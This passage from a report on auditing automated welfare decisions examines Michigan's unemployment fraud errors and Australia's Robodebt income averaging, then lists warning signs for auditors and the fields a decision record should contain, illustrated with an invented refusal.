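Re-review also found a common cause of error that individual appeals had not fixed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 reviews of cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the 6,872 reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks. Only 0.5% of the reversals arose because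 the state's hearing system had sent the case back.

Many people had little chance to appeal. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the system's forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. Those who did appeal joined a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

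Appeal records can also make an unexamined finding look sound. In a Michigan Court of Appeals case (2023), a claimant named Scott had protested 2014 fraud findings after the deadline, saying she never received the notices. An administrative law judge didn't believe her, and an appeals commission and a trial court upheld the result. A simple count would record three failed appeals, though much of the dispute was about notice and the missed deadline. Auditors should count appeals rejected for lateness separately from those in which someone examined the facts.

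The effects of the agency's error also often lasted beyond the reversals and repayment. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes claimants who lost homes to foreclosure or went bankrupt, and who continued to fail credit checks long after the agency had fixed the system.

### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar arithmetic. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the welfare agency spread people's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Casual workers who had reported correctly could appear to owe money, and had to find old payslips or bank statements to prove otherwise. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered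 about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

This time, the appeal records identified the fault itself. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the use of averaging and about 114 accepted it. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The 431 decisions, about one for every thousand people pursued, couldn't show how many debts were wrong, but a single well-reasoned ruling was enough to show that the method was unlawful.

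The government had lost about 29 such cases by the end of May 2017 but kept the scheme running for another two and a half years. Kyrou explains that this was possible partly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, and the department never appealed them to the next level, where publication was usual. In May 2018 officials advised against one challenge because it would expose averaging to public scrutiny. The department also didn't tell the tribunal about earlier rulings when new cases arose, and nobody informed the department's head.

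The department also relied on the 114 favourable decisions to argue that the tribunal was divided. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that those decisions hadn't considered the law that might make averaging unlawful. An auditor therefore has to read the tribunal's reasons as well as count who won.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch testified she had not read one important ruling. She said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. Shared equally, the decisions would have come to fewer than three per person each month.

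The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The last individually assessed payments are expected by the end of July 2028. The settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt claim had contributed to that death.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal. By law, the new tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and the tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications. It can also compel agencies to attend hearings. Kyrou is confident that the combined measures would stop another Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives some reason for doubt. In October 2024 the social services department announced that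 it would review certain debts using its own reading of the law, even though the old tribunal had cast doubt on its method in an August ruling. The ruling predates the new powers, so this case doesn't test them, but it shows that a department can know about an adverse ruling and not follow it.

### Signs of failure

Some faults develop after a system has passed its first audit, so the agency should keep checking for them.

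| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Appeals fall but errors don't | Compare appeals per 1,000 refusals with the error rate in random re-reviews |
| Reversals never reach the model's owners | Trace a sample of reversals and see whether anyone looked for similar cases or changed the model |
| The estimate of *r* is out of date | Compare its date with changes to deadlines, staffing, forms and waiting times |
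| Staff use recourse data for another purpose | Inspect access logs, and run the paired cases through the agency's fraud and debt systems |

Appeals can fall without refusals becoming more accurate, so a drop isn't necessarily good news. If appeals drop from 100 to 60 per 1,000 refusals while re-reviews keep finding that 130 are wrong, appeals can correct at most 60 of those 130 mistakes, down from 100.

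The Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies and found that most had no agency-wide approach to improving their decisions after tribunal cases. It recommended that senior managers receive quarterly figures on how often the tribunal overturns decisions, how often cases settle or people withdraw them, and how long cases take. Settlements matter because an agency can avoid adverse rulings by settling its weakest cases, and its overturn rate will then understate how often its decisions are wrong.

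Information about individuals goes out of date too. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the flags meant to protect vulnerable people from Robodebt often expired. The Royal Commission recommended ending automatic expiry, so that staff would have to contact the person before removing a flag. An estimate of *r*, however, should expire. If nobody renews it, the agency should assume a lower correction rate until it has new data, because overestimating *r* does more harm than underestimating it.

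In the fraud and debt systems, changing the recourse information in a paired case should not change the output. People disclose that they need help with letters in order to get that help. If the fraud team uses the same field to choose whom to investigate, applicants have good reason to stop disclosing that need.

### What each decision record must contain

All of these checks depend on what the agency recorded at the time. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a record should answer so that a later reader can explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Its examples are dataset labels, images and clinical trial registers, but the questions also suit benefits decisions. The entries below are for an invented refusal in which Daniel's score is 0.30.

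| Question | Entry in Daniel's record |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim? | Daniel applied for the monthly grant on 3 March |
| Why was the answer uncertain? | A $220 deposit could be income or a loan |
| What was the evidence? | Application form, and bank data from 1 March |
| Who or what decided? | Model version 4, with no human reviewer |
| What was the rule, and how did it apply? | Policy version 3; threshold 0.35 because he accepted help; score 0.30 |
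| What was the result, and what does it cover? | Refusal of this application only |
| What does it not establish? | That Daniel is ineligible or dishonest |
| What does it depend on? | The deposit being income, and a correction rate of 10% measured in January |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, from the saved file and model |
| How can he challenge it? | By phone or in person by 2 April; a bank statement and the lender's letter may settle it |

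To audit the weighting, the agency must also record what happened after the decision, including the date of any appeal, the reason for any reversal and the date the money arrived. It should store Daniel's reason for needing help in a separate record with limited access, because the decision record only has to show that he accepted the help.

Automatic checks can find missing entries, but they can't determine whether an entry is useful or true. Brandes found that a record could pass a check of its structure even when its claim, rule, limits and route of challenge were all blank. Further checks can catch blank fields, contradictions and records created long after the decision, but a false record that is consistent passes them all. The auditor should therefore compare a sample of records with evidence that the decision-maker doesn't control, such as the bank's record of when Daniel was paid.
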